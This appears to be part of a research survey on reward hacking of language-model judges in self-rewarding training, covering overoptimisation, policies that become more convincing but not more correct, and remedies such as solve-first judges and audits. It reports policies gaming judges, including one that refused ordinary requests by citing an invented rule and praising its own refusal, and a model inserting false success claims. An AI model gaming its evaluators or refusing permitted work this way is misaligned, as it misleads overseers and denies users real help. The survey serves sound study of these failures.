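| Learning from self-written questions | Agreement among the model's answers | Several rounds | Declined as invalid and repeated questions accumulated |
| Voting on about 17,000 problems | The model's majority answer | Up to about 1,000 steps | Rose, then fell |
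| Voting on 32 or 128 problems | The model's majority answer | 600 steps | No collapse |
| Checking its own Countdown solutions | The model's verdict on simple arithmetic | 500–600 steps | True success kept rising |
| Self-rewarding language models | The model's written verdicts | 2 rounds | Win rate rose, school mathematics fell slightly |
| MASS | The model's comparisons of work done with tools | 2 cycles | Research tasks improved, terminal tasks did not |
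| Fine-tuning on a predecessor's text | None | Up to 20 cycles | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Continued preference optimisation | A fixed preference for the newest answers | Several cycles | Traits grew |
| Self-chosen reward without criteria | The model's own number | 600 steps, 60 runs | A different persona in every run |

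## When does training make answers more convincing instead of more correct?

A judge without an answer key can only assess whether an answer looks right. It will accept some wrong answers, and training on its verdicts rewards those as much as correct ones. If convincing mistakes are easier for the policy to learn than correct solutions, its scores rise while its answers get no better. This is *reward hacking* of a judge, and it can happen without the model intending it. Nothing inside the training loop corrects the error, just as nothing inside lookahead corrects a misjudged final state.

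### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem for trained reward models. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators. They trained policies on the scores of other reward models and checked the results with the gold one. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, then fell. If d is that square root, the gain in true reward follows

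$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, true reward peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting level by 148. The decline after the peak is called *overoptimisation*.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

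In these experiments, training helped at first and hurt later. When a language model judges correctness without an answer key, training can fail to help even at first.

### A 94% pass rate at 20% accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of their answers to school math problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The main experiment ran two rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model and repeated this three times. A program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the correct ones, but training did not use these results.

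Zhou deliberately suppressed reasoning by requiring the policy to reply immediately in a fixed format, with a final answer and a short explanation. Accuracy was only 21% in this format, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Over the two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. To find out whether the judge had become more lenient or the answers more convincing, Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the old ones and 89% of the new ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The new wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

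A control run used the same procedure but rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed almost constant, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only three points, which shows that this setup could teach the model little arithmetic even with perfect rewards. The judge therefore only partly explains the flat accuracy in the original run.

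The result also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### How large can the gap become?

The difference between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy depends on three numbers. Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate), and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The judge passes A(1 − FNR) of all answers rightly and (1 − A)FPR wrongly. Subtracting A from the total gives

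$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,\text{FPR} - A\,\text{FNR}.$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. With these rates, the formula gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which equals the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. Zhou gives detailed post-training rates for the mildest of the three runs, in which the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of correct ones. These rates produce a gap of 0.716, slightly below the three-run average of 0.735. Most of the gap therefore existed before the first update, and training widened it by about 0.23 on average.

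Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − A, so hacking can do the most damage when accuracy is low. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, so the ceiling was 0.164, and the gap after training was 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge was slightly too strict, with a gap of −0.041.

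The ceiling depends on how often a model succeeds at a task, regardless of the model's size. A current frontier model has almost no gap on school mathematics but can have a large one on difficult tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming tests, GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its finished work were 38 points too optimistic on average, before any training on those reviews.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

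A natural defence is to use a different judge. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

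Every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers, though the increase was much smaller for Llama. Requiring all three to agree helped little. If the judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted a wrong answer 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 ≈ 47% of the time, but the measured figure was 55%. Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks, so each is more likely to accept a more plausible mistake.

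Using the panel as the training reward made wrong answers more convincing to the judges without changing accuracy. The share of wrong answers that all three panel members accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, picking the highest-rated one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

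### Frozen judges can be fooled too

Zhou used the same model as policy and judge, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept them separate and never updated the judge. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, and the reward was its relative preference for "Yes" over "No". The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 test problems, before training and after 150 updates.

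| Frozen judge | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting level. Accuracy on randomly sampled training answers rose early on, but in the four combinations that Wang checked, this was mostly sharpening. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so it could have improved more than it did under the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be noise, so its failure to improve under the judges is only weak evidence about them. Its collapse under the weakest judges is stronger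 evidence.

With the OLMo-2-1B judge, the final gap was 98 points. Zhou predicts the largest possible gap from accuracy before training, and here that prediction would have been 67 points. The prediction fails if training destroys accuracy.

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but families differed widely at similar sizes. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 76%, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 89%. The policy didn't need a special trick to fool the judges. In one solution that the large Qwen judge accepted, every step is right until the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

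These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and the training had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Both choices make reward hacking easier.

### How accurate must a self-judge be?

Zhu and colleagues controlled how many mistakes the judge made at the start by adding errors to its first-round verdicts only. They define *self-reward fidelity* as the agreement between a model's verdicts on its own current answers and those of an outside evaluator, here GPT-5. The table extends their comparison of changing and frozen judges, for Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts, to other starting levels of fidelity.

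| Correct verdicts reversed | Initial agreement | Change in quality over three rounds | Part after the first update, judge changing | Part after the first update, judge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.8% | +2.3 | – | – |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the middle column shows the version whose judge changes. Improvement turned into decline somewhere between 80.6% and 76.3% initial agreement. At 72.1%, the first update caused a drop of only half a point, but it also changed the judge that labelled the next round.

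The turning point varies between experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that the quality of Llama-3.2-3B, which started at 71.8% agreement, fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any added errors. It improved only when they corrected at least 30% of the model's wrong verdicts (about 80% agreement). On a set of science questions, however, Qwen-3-4B started at 78.5% and improved slightly. In the Llama-3.1-8B series, the loss after the first update was smaller at 67.8% agreement (9.2 points) than at 72.1%, so the loss did not always shrink as agreement rose.

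Agreement with GPT-5 is also a coarse measure of a judge. At the start, 89.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the real judge did. The false-positive and false-negative rates are more informative because they show which kind of mistake the policy can exploit.

Zhu and colleagues also found that manipulating only the training prompts can turn improvement into decline.

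The frozen judge remained reliable here but failed in Wang's experiments. One likely reason is that only 10% of the answers in the safety task were bad at the start, compared with 39 to 67% in Wang's mathematics task. Another is that the safety task involved less training, with three rounds of preference optimisation, whereas Wang's used at least 150 updates of unrestrained reinforcement learning. Neither experiment varied these factors separately.

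### Answers that fool stronger judges

In mathematics, an answer key can show when answers have become more convincing but not more correct. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, looked at general requests that have no answer key. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores.

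Judges that immediately gave a score failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the top score with their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for drift didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, although the rubric raised the judge's agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale.

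Some policies were trained on scores from judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. These policies also scored well when gpt-oss-120b judged them, but Liu and colleagues found that one, a Llama-3.1-8B policy, did so with a trick. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't enable it to detect the pattern.

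The policies' scores with the gold standard rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly, which suggests that they learned the strategy late. Zhou's loops lasted two to five rounds and Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 updates, which is too short to rule out a similar strategy emerging later.

### Making the judge solve the problem first

The remedy with the largest measured effect requires the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. After Zhou added the requirement, the judge accepted only 1.2% of them, even though it could still see the policy's answer.

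A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so it must have been influenced by the answer it was judging.

Zhou also had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and used the result as the training reward. Over two rounds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the change prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

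Solving first requires the judge to write a full solution to every problem, and it needs a final answer that a program can compare. The judge must also be good at the task. On the coding problems, solving first narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The mathematics test was unusually favourable, since the judge could solve 93% of the problems while the policy, restricted to short replies, solved 21%. If the policy could reason as freely as the judge, the judge's answer would be little better than one more sample from the policy, and the method would resemble a majority vote. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer.

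### Frozen and slowly changing judges

When the labels are good, the model improves slightly less with a frozen judge. In Zhu and colleagues' runs without added errors, quality reached about 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a changing one. Freezing the judge also requires keeping a second copy of the model.

As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues let the judge change but weakened the part of each update that would most affect its verdicts on 16 sample answers. Without added errors, quality reached 91.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below the 88.6% at which it started. The method added 2.4% to the running time. Another approach, Co-rewarding, takes its rewards from a slowly updated copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues credit it with stabilising training but don't test it against their own method.

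### A share of checkable reward

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes judge hacking in the training of a large model that predicts how an environment, such as a terminal or a website, will respond to an agent's action. A judge scores each prediction on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25 points. During training, the model learned to insert statements that the operation had succeeded and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

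The team responded with three measures. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25 points, and the team combines the two kinds of reward in a ratio of nine to one. The judge must grade predictable content by exact match. The judge receives only the prediction, without the model's reasoning.

The team says that the program's checks effectively reduce reward hacking, but it reports no experiment that removes the checks and keeps the other two measures. If the ratio is a weighting applied to each prediction, passing the check adds 2.5 points out of 25. A wrong prediction would then still win if the judge preferred it by 2.8 points or more. The checks take little compute to run, but someone has to write them, and they cover only the part of the task that a program can verify.

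### Fresh labels and debate

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it made optimisation less flexible.

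Real human labels are slower and more expensive to collect than simulated ones, and they can have the same problem. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them.

Google DeepMind has tested debate, in which a second model criticises the answer and the first one replies before the judge decides. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that reinforcement learning against a language-model judge leads to reward hacking and that adding an opponent reduces it. The opponent and the longer transcripts require extra computation. However, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that agents in a related game between a prover and an estimator learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, although theory predicts honest behaviour.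 A debate format therefore needs to be tested in training even if it has theoretical guarantees.

### Held-out audits

An audit can show a developer when to stop, although it doesn't prevent hacking. It can also need few labels. Zhu and colleagues used small random samples to estimate how often the judge agreed with GPT-5 for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds. In a healthy run, the full evaluation gave 91.1% agreement, and samples of 32 labels averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. In a damaged run, the full evaluation gave 74.4%, and the small samples averaged 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Even 32 labels per round would usually have been enough to distinguish the two runs.

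The labels have to come from a source that the policy can't fool in the same way. Zhou's audit used known answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge and a public benchmark with a different judge both failed as auditors, but people who read the outputs noticed the invented rules at once, because an absurd refusal is easy to recognise. A subtle error in a long proof or a large program might escape human readers too, and none of these experiments tested an audit for that case.
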